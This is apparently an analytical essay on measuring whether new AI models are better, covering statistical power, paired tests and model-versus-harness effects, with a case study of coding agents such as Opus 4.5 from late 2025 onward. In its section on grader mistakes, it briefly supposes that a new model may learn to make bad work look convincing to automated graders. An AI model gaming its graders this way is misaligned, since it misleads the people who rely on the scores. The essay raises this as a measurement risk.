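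The 15 tasks with matching results don't help to decide which model is better. The other five split 4 to 1. If the models were equally good, each of those five would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 36 points. This result is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better, although "65% against 50%" sounds convincing.

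This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. However many tasks are tested, at least six must change for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and if only six change, all must change in the same direction.

### How many tasks are enough

Before running anything, it is possible to work out how many tasks a given gain requires. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, known as 80% power. If each model gets its own independent tasks,

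tasks per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and 80% standards. For 50% against 65%, this gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or 167. A slightly more exact version gives about 170 per model, so 340 tasks in all.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces this a lot because it removes differences in difficulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, and differences between models for only 2.7%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that using the same tasks for both typically halves the variance of the difference between them. That would cut the requirement to about 85 tasks, with both models attempting each one.

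Liu and Han's results give a similar figure and also show what repeated runs add. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the model typically changed the result on 26% of them, and simply running the same model again changed 13%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates these two sources of variation. With Liu and Han's rates and K runs of each model on each task, it becomes

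tasks = 7.85 × (0.1075 + 0.13 ÷ K) ÷ 0.0225

| Design for detecting 50% against 65% | Tasks to collect | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 340 | 340 |
| Same tasks, one run per model | 83 | 166 |
| Same tasks, three runs per model | 53 | 318 |
| Same tasks, ten runs per model | 42 | 840 |

Repeated runs are useful when good tasks are scarce and computing is cheap. But even with unlimited runs, this test would need 38 tasks, because a smaller set might suit one of the models by chance. How much pairing reduces the number of tasks needed also depends on the work. If differences between tasks explained only a third of the variation, as in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a test that ran each model once per task would need about 113 tasks.

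With 20 tasks and the same rates of change, a real 15-point gain would reach significance only about one time in ten. Twenty tasks can reveal a much larger change. If the old model solved 5 and the new one 15, with 11 tasks changing in the new model's favour and 1 against it, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has recommended starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, according to Bashmatica's *A component that changes without a commit*. A set that size is good for finding gross faults but too small to detect modest improvements.

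Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as much data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Fixing ten bugs from one project may depend each time on whether the model understands the project's unusual layout, so those bugs provide less evidence than ten bugs from ten projects. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the margin of error three times as large. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as many tasks.

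Checking many kinds of work separately also produces false alarms. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing models, corrected a public comparison for this and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

### Separate the model from the harness

When a company releases a new model and a new harness together, a replay of the whole package can't show which one helped. That takes four combinations. In this invented example, each runs on the same tasks:

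| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The total rise is 30 points. The new harness adds 12 points with the old model, and the new model adds 10 with the old harness. If those gains added up, the new model with the new harness would score 62%. It scores 70%, so the remaining 8 points come from using the two together. Perhaps the new harness lets an agent check its own work, and only the new model makes good use of the results.

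Someone who had already installed the new harness would see the new model add 18 points, while someone who kept the old harness would see it add 10, and both would be right about their own setup. Combining the effects as odds instead of percentage points doesn't explain the extra 8 points. The harness alone multiplies the odds of success by 1.625 and the model alone by 1.5, and applying both multipliers would give only 62%.

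The combined effect is the hardest part to measure because it depends on all four scores. With 100 independent tasks for each combination, its 95% interval would run from about −11 to 27 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 1,165 tasks per combination, though using the same tasks for all four combinations would reduce that number. A small team can often show that the package is better, but not how much of the improvement comes from the combined effect.

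Published results show that the combination of model and harness matters. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses, and no harness was consistently best. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model. Otherwise, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness.

Starace found larger effects on general research tasks, up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7. But that figure excludes attempts that hit a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The harnesses also had somewhat different tools. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), Sydney Lewis gave a model very little room for its working record. A harness that shortened old material and intervened when the model got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72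 out of 169. A harness may therefore matter most when it removes a limit that was stopping the model, and a test on short, easy jobs could miss this effect.

### Practical obstacles

Companies retire old models, sometimes before a user has tested them, so it is best to run the current model several times on the saved tasks while it is still available. The finished work should be kept along with the scores so that graders can mark it blind later. If a new harness comes out before the new model, the old model should be run in that harness too, because a full comparison needs both models in both harnesses and the old model can't be tested after it is retired. A model with downloadable weights is a useful reference because it can be kept unchanged. If its score changes between two test dates, the test conditions have probably changed.

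A model or harness can also change without notice. Bashmatica recalls that GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between two versions with the same name. Harnesses change much more often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that users usually blamed the model when an update made things worse. When the researchers tested the same model with 35 releases of the Qwen Code harness, success on 50 tasks did not significantly improve, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Testers should therefore record the exact model and harness versions and turn off automatic updates. Some providers don't let testers stay on one model version, as Starace found with Google's preview model.

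The cost of a test depends mainly on the length of the jobs. Lambert puts a thorough run of a modern set of agent benchmarks at more than $100,000. A private replay can be much cheaper. Liu and Han paid about $0.40 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard bug repairs, so 166 runs at that price would cost less than $70. The staff time needed to collect and grade the tasks will usually cost more than that. Willison has published a small tool, smevals, that stores the runs separately from the grading, so a team can correct a faulty marking scheme without paying for the runs again.

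Mistakes by automated graders can hide a gain. Suppose a grader passes 20% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. True success rates of 50% and 65% would then appear as 55% and 65.5%, which shrinks the gain from 15 points to 10.5. The problem is worse if the new model has learned to make bad work look convincing, because the grader will then pass more of its bad work. People can check for this by marking a random sample of both models' work.

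Some work, such as a strategy paper or the design of a large program, has no agreed score. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes giving an agent a problem that he is already working on. He argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that only someone who has grappled with a problem can judge the solution. This method is slow, and Goedecke took about three months to conclude that GPT-5 was very good at agentic work.

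That kind of testing is realistic but not blind, and it covers few tasks. A team can strengthen it by having a second expert choose between unlabelled drafts and by recording later outcomes, such as how much of a draft remains after editing. These outcomes matter more when the model knows more than its user. Goedecke compares such a user to a weak chess player who loses to every chess program and so can't tell which is strongest.

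### Match the result to an explanation

Real results often fit more than one row of this table. In the invented example above, two rows would apply, because part of the gain came from the model, part from the harness and part from using them together.

| Result of the replay | Explanation it supports | Commonest wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| In the same harness, the new model does better on ordinary work and on control tasks | Broad gain | "This is a step change." The gain may be no larger than the trend predicted. |
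| The new model does better on one kind of work, but the controls hardly change | Targeted gain | "The gain isn't real." It may be real and exactly what the user needs. |
| The old model improves about as much when it gets the new harness, settings or budget | A change around the model | "The new model did it." The launch only happened at the same time. |
| Both models do about equally well under the same conditions, in a test large enough to detect the claimed gain | A change in the person judging | "The user imagined it." The user may have learned to get more from either model. |

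## A worked case: coding agents in November 2025 and after

Most people who reported a jump in coding agents at the end of 2025 were using them on their own projects and did not run the old model on the same work. But their accounts have dates, so we can compare them with test scores, usage figures and what the companies changed in those weeks.

### What programmers reported

In October 2025 Karpathy said of AI agents that "they just don't work". He still wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he programmed in roughly two decades. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he said the change had not been gradual and attributed it to the models' higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity.

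Karpathy still advised people with important code to watch the agents "like a hawk". The agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He said the main benefit was being able to take on projects that hadn't been worth the effort before, rather than speed. So he used "work" to mean that agents had become worth using under supervision.

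Willison's *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* quotes Max Woolf, a data scientist who had been sceptical of agents. Woolf called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than coding models released just months earlier. He had tried to make the newer models fail by giving them jobs that would have taken him months, but they kept doing the jobs correctly.

Some other programmers saw nothing like this. In January 2026 the Hacker News user terabytest posted an *Ask HN* request for evidence that coding agents did more good than harm, because the enthusiasm online didn't match the user's own results. Another programmer, trying to build a note-taking app from scratch with Opus 4.5, noticed almost no change since August, even with a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan. But a third, working on a million-line program, found Opus 4.5 a clear step up from Sonnet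 4.5 and said that using agents for 80 to 90% of changes had finally become worthwhile.

The type of project doesn't explain who was impressed, because the accounts conflict. Lambert, who was as enthusiastic as Karpathy, found agents much easier to use on new projects than in large existing programs.

### One programmer's verdict over a year

Willison publicly judged Opus 4.5 three times. He gave his first verdict on 24 November 2025, after a weekend using a preview of the model. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, Opus had done most of the work on 20 commits (saved sets of changes) to his program sqlite-utils, affecting 39 files. He returned to Sonnet 4.5 for the few remaining issues and kept working at the same pace. He called Opus 4.5 excellent, but couldn't say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference.

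By 4 January 2026 Willison was calling it an inflection point. On 24 November 2026 he recalled Opus 4.5 as the first model he had used in Claude Code whose default result was generally right. With earlier models, he wrote, he had to correct the agent too often for using it to be a clear gain.

This story may seem neater in hindsight than it was. The 2026 account leaves out the evening when Sonnet kept up. In January Willison also listed GPT-5.2 among the November models, although OpenAI released it in December, and he later credited the GPT-5.1 family. But the January verdict came only six weeks after the release, so a year's hindsight can't explain it.

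Practice could explain more of it, since he had spent December experimenting with the new tools. Sonnet's tasks may also have been easier, because Opus had already done several large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

One evening is also a very small test. Suppose Opus gets a job right the first time 90% of the time and Sonnet 75%. Sonnet would still get four jobs in a row right 32% of the time, and the user would see no difference. But over 100 jobs, the user would have to correct Sonnet about 25 times and Opus about 10 times, which is hard to miss. Willison's verdicts of November and January therefore fit a moderate improvement that took weeks of use to notice. They would also fit if the model was no better and he had spent a month learning how to use it, so they need to be checked against the scores.

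### Test scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 compares the model with Sonnet 4.5 on many tests. The last column of this table gives the change in the odds of success, which accounts for the different starting scores.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 77.2% | 80.9% | 3.7 points | 1.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 50.0% | 57.8% | 7.8 points | 1.37 |
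| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 61.4% | 66.3% | 4.9 points | 1.24 |
| MCP Atlas (using outside tools) | 43.8% | 62.3% | 18.5 points | 2.12 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.4% | 87.0% | 3.6 points | 1.33 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 89.1% | 90.8% | 1.7 points | 1.21 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 13.6% | 37.6% | 24.0 points | 3.83 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 fixed 18 or 19 more of the 500 bugs than Sonnet 4.5, and its failure rate was about a sixth lower. The gain was far smaller than an order of magnitude and close to the recent pace. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% in early August, Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.7 points higher eight weeks later, and Opus 4.5 added 3.7 points in another eight weeks.

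The gain on Terminal-Bench depends on which scores are compared. Willison gave Sonnet 4.5's score as 42.8% when OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, five days before Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported 50.0% for the same model, partly because it gave the test machines more resources. It had found that up to 13% of attempts could fail because the machines ran short, mostly of memory. When this happened, it doubled the limits for every model it tested, which brought such failures below 1%.

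This repair probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports in a footnote that better hosting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 54.2% to 56.7% and GPT-5.1's from 47.6% to 48.6%. Both gains are much smaller than the 7.2 points between the two Sonnet scores. Other test settings probably differed as well.

The fair comparison uses Anthropic's results for both models with the same reasoning allowance, and shows a gain of 7.8 points, from 50.0% to 57.8%. Opus reached the headline score of 59.3% with double that allowance. Comparing 59.3% with the old 42.8% would give a gain of 16.5 points, more than twice as large. Even the smaller gain exceeds Sonnet 4.5's 3.5-point lead over Opus 4.1, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so 7.8 points is about seven tasks.

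Test answers in the training data may have raised some scores. Anthropic filtered the data in three ways and still found questions and solutions from AIME, a mathematics contest, in the remaining data. On one problem, Opus 4.5 derived a fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but then gave their sum as 237, the correct answer. The AIME case shows that the filters could fail, but it isn't evidence that the coding scores were inflated.

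On general measures, Opus 4.5 was not clearly ahead of its competitors. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5.1 at 70 on the company's index of ten benchmarks, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73, but came first on a harder version of Terminal-Bench, with 44%.

The increase looked larger on METR's time horizon measure. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest figure it had published at the time, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5, which had held the record in August, was at 2 hours 18 minutes on the same tasks.

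How far Opus 4.5 was from the trend depends on which trend is used. The next table projects GPT-5's result forward 109 days, to the release of Opus 4.5, using the doubling times and estimates that METR published in January 2026, when it revised its tasks.

| Tasks and doubling time | Forecast | Measured | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 196 days | 203 minutes | 289 minutes | 14 weeks ahead |
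| Original tasks, 109 days | 276 minutes | 289 minutes | 1 week ahead |
| Revised tasks, 89 days | 500 minutes | 320 minutes | 8 weeks behind |

These forecasts are rough because they start from a single model, and METR's estimates of the doubling time include Opus 4.5. The release looks early against the slowest trend, which covers the period since 2019. It doesn't look like a jump against the two faster trends, which cover only the period since 2024, when progress had already sped up. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks spans about three and a half doublings, so none of these three comparisons is secure.

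People who used only Anthropic's models had more reason to notice a jump. The horizon rose only from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 122 for Sonnet 4.5, then to 289 for Opus 4.5. But the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also depended on METR's software. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's in the old system, but 1.6 times as long when METR ran the same tasks in its new one.

Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success is the result that least fits the enthusiasm. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts it at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. This figure should have risen if Opus 4.5 had become much more dependable at everyday jobs. It is also uncertain, and METR's tasks don't let a person step in with a correction, as Karpathy and Willison could. Still, the tests show no break in November large enough to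 match what the enthusiasts described.

### Commits and pull requests

The change in behaviour is much easier to see. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. The article projected that the share would pass 20% by the end of the year.

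GitHub was struggling with the load by April. Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* relays figures from GitHub's chief technology officer, including 90 million merged pull requests (proposed changes to a project) a month. GitHub attributed the growth to work by agents, which had accelerated sharply since mid-December 2025. In October it had started preparing for ten times its capacity. By February it had decided it needed to plan for 30 times its scale at the time, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

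These numbers make it hard to dismiss the reports as talk among a few enthusiasts, but they measure how much people used agents and are weak evidence of how good the code was. An agent may make ten commits for work that a person would save as one. Usage also rises when a tool gets cheaper, when subscribers get higher limits, or when people hear about it from friends.

The tenfold plan shows that GitHub expected enormous growth before any of the November models existed. The acceleration came about three weeks after Opus 4.5, as one would expect if people needed time to try the tools and change their habits, but a change to the tools in December would produce the same pattern.

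### Was it the training?

The scores in the earlier table look more like a broad gain than a targeted one. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.25 on bug repair, 1.33 on science questions and 1.21 on general knowledge. If Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 to repair bugs at the expense of everything else, the odds should have risen clearly more on bug repair than on the other two tests, and they didn't. The other two tests are imperfect controls, because developers care about science questions too. The comparison also can't show the effect of any coding training that Sonnet 4.5 had already received.

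Only MCP Atlas and ARC-AGI-2 stand out. Anthropic corrected its system card to disclose that it had trained on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, including the public test set. ARC-AGI-2 has similar puzzles, so some of the 24-point gain on it may well come from targeted training. Anthropic did not train on the private puzzles used for the reported scores.

There is little direct evidence about training on code. OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model trained to work through compaction, in which the model shortens the record of its work when it runs out of room and continues. This training was aimed at long coding jobs. The training section of Anthropic's card mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but not programming environments. Karpathy's account of a year of RLVR makes it very likely that both companies had trained heavily on code with automatic checks,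 but it doesn't establish how much of the November improvement came from that training.

Programmers have guessed at the causes. Woolf (2026) suggests in *Codex*, a collection of his posts, that newer models may have had special training in Rust, a less common programming language that he had found older models wrote poorly. A reader disagreed in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, a discussion started by facundoolano on the site Lobsters, saying that almost every model they had used had written the Rust they wanted on the first try. So it isn't clear that there was a general jump in Rust ability for special training to explain.

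The programmer Dan Luu wondered why models remained so bad at writing software tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he passes on the explanation he got when he asked around, which is that models gain skills when people build environments for them, and that these skills only sometimes generalise. This is hearsay, but targeted training would leave the kind of weakness he describes. In June 2026, well after the supposed jump, he still found that models wrote poor tests unless someone steered them closely.

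A steady fall in errors over a year of training on code could have changed people's work without any break in the trend. One early customer told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 made 50 to 75% fewer errors in calling tools and building programs. Anthropic picked this comment for its launch post and gave no baseline, so the figure may not be typical, but an improvement of that size would make many jobs worth delegating. In the earlier 50-step example, halving a 3% error rate per step raises the chance of finishing from 22% to 47%.

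### Was it the software, the price or the holidays?

In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Lambert wrote that Claude Code seemed to get much better at least some weeks after Anthropic had put Opus 4.5 into it. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced "massive real (or perceived) gains". In *December Awakening*, the software executive Jack Ivers similarly attributed the start of the acceleration to Opus 4.5 in November and a further boost to improvements in the Claude Code harness in December.

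Neither of them identified the December change, but some changes from release day are on record. Anthropic updated Claude Code's Plan Mode so that the agent asked clarifying questions and wrote a plan the user could edit before it started work. Clear instructions would also help an older model.

A December update can't fully explain the perceived improvement, because some people were impressed earlier. Woolf recalls that, around Thanksgiving, programmers' forums were already full of stories about how much better Opus 4.5 was than Sonnet 4.5. He had tried it himself by then, and moved to the terminal version of Claude Code only after his first successes. Changes to Claude Code also can't explain why OpenAI's Codex became reliably useful to Willison that autumn. Either both companies improved their harnesses at about the same time, which is possible, or their models had both reached a similar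 level.

Woolf's own comparison has another flaw, because he changed his instructions as well as the model. He had used Sonnet 4.5 without a file of standing instructions, which an agent reads before each job. For Opus 4.5 he added one, with detailed rules about code style and tools, and wrote longer and more exact prompts. He says he wouldn't be surprised if such a file were the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who don't. His first test of Opus, a script to collect data about YouTube videos, worked at the first attempt, but he doesn't report giving Sonnet the same file and prompt.

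He did have one earlier failure to compare against. For years he had asked new models to write a Rust program that draws word clouds, and the results had always been too incomplete to work. After reading his post, Willison gave Claude Code a similar request in February 2026, and it succeeded. This is decent evidence that something had become possible since the earlier attempts, but it doesn't show that the change happened in November, because nobody in this exchange reported running the request on Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness.

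Anthropic also cut the price of Opus by two-thirds on release day, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It removed special limits on Opus and gave its heavier subscribers about as many Opus tokens as they had previously had with Sonnet. For many people, the upgrade was therefore also a move from Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet, to its most expensive line, Opus.

Anthropic reported that at medium effort Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench score with 76% fewer output tokens. For every million output tokens Sonnet used, at a cost of $15, Opus reached the same score for $6. Shorter output also means less waiting. Lower costs bring more jobs past the delegation threshold, but cheaper access to Opus can't alone explain better code. The previous Opus scored lower than Sonnet 4.5 on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so people who couldn't afford it weren't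 missing out on better code.

The software author Martin Fowler agrees with Willison that the Christmas break gave people time to learn the new tools, but in *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) he gives the main credit to Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness. More practice would explain why enthusiasm and the use of agents grew from mid-December, though not why some programmers had noticed a difference in November.

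High expectations are unlikely to explain why the two most quoted converts changed their minds. Karpathy had dismissed agents in public, and Woolf suspected that Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 just before a holiday because it was disappointing. But sceptics who change their minds have more reason to write about it than people who found a model slightly better, and they get more attention. The published accounts therefore probably overstate how much improvement the typical user noticed.

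### Persistence in the summer, 3D games in the autumn

Willison has since identified two more jumps. He dates one to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, became unavailable after three days under US export controls, and returned on 1 July. He now uses the term "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and supplies the tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display fault in the Safari browser, it devised a way to take screenshots and built a server to record what the page was doing. Later models in the same class used five microphones to locate the source of a beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres.

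Fable 5 was only two weeks ahead of trend on Epoch's general index, so that index doesn't support a step change. Persistence had also been growing for some time. In early 2026, Karpathy was already praising agents for working on problems long after a person would have given up. Persistence also uses tokens and requires a harness that lets the model keep going. As in November, the summer's change therefore seems to have come from steady improvement that made a new kind of job worth handing to an agent.

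Training could encourage this persistence. If a grader rewards only a finished job, attempts in which the model builds a missing tool will earn more reward than attempts in which it gives up. This is an inference from how RLVR works, and Willison cites no statement from Anthropic about it. The examples range from a browser fault to a noise in a room, which suggests that the persistence isn't confined to one trained task.

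The autumn claim is different because it concerns a narrow skill. Willison noticed that over about four months, leading AI models had become very good at 3D modelling, in the program Blender or by writing code for a web browser. He saw the first signs in Fable 5 and much stronger results from Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 family.

His attempts at games followed the same pattern. In August Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that looked right but played very poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a much better one, but it became dull after about 90 seconds. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, then made the strategy game he found deeply entertaining. At two conferences afterwards, people showed him games of their own that he thought were worth playing.

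The gain in 3D modelling is the more likely result of training on new tasks. It is a specific skill that models from three companies acquired within a few months. Developers buy training environments from some of the same suppliers, so they could easily have started on 3D work at about the same time. The work also suits automatic grading, because software can render an object from several angles and a second model can compare the pictures with the request. Willison wonders whether the labs were working on spatial awareness for robots and got 3D modelling as a side effect, or the other way round.

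None of that is evidence that any company did it. A general improvement in vision and coding could also have made 3D work possible at several companies at once, and the skill may have emerged more gradually than it seemed. One of Anthropic's early customers had already said in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 was the only model that could do some of the customer's hardest 3D visualisations. Willison had also begun asking for whole games, which gave him more chances to notice the skill. A benchmark of 3D tasks with results for each release since 2025 would show whether there was a sudden improvement. Researchers could test whether the improvement was targeted by adding spatial tasks that no developer is likely to have trained for, such as working out how to load oddly shaped furniture into a van.

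### Verdicts, and the replay that would settle more

Good evidence supports a broad gain in November 2025, but its size was ordinary. Opus 4.5 improved on nearly everything Anthropic tested, including tasks that had little to do with programming. Its coding scores were at most somewhat ahead of the recent pace, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish a step change.

A year of training on checkable code is the most plausible reason the agents had become good enough to use, but the evidence is circumstantial. The scores don't suggest that the November release brought an unusually large gain confined to coding. Targeted training is a more plausible explanation for the 3D skill of autumn 2026, although there is even less direct evidence in that case.

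The price cut, higher limits and Plan Mode that arrived with Opus 4.5 almost certainly contributed, since they would have made agents more useful even without a better model. It is unknown whether a later update to Claude Code caused much of the improvement, because the evidence for this is two people's impressions of the timing.

People's habits also changed, which probably explains much of the delay between the release and the surge in use, but this doesn't explain away the improvement. Karpathy and Willison said the agents were better, and they also gave the agents far more of their work and kept doing so for months.

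It is still unclear how much the harness and the user's instructions added. Rerunning ordinary jobs saved from the autumn of 2025 could measure this, provided Anthropic still offers the old models and the old software still runs. The test would run Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in both the version of Claude Code from just before 24 November and one from mid-January, with the same instructions throughout. Also running Opus 4.1 would show how fast the models had been improving before.

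If Opus 4.5 beats Sonnet 4.5 in the old harness by much more than Sonnet 4.5 beats Opus 4.1, the model made a real jump on this kind of work. If both models improve about equally in the January harness, Lambert was right to suspect the product. Repeating part of the test with and without the instructions file Woolf wrote would show how much of his tenfold improvement came from that file.

Willison published the changes that Opus 4.5 made to sqlite-utils that weekend. Someone could start by restoring the program to its earlier state and giving Sonnet 4.5 the large refactorings, instead of the few issues left on Sunday night.
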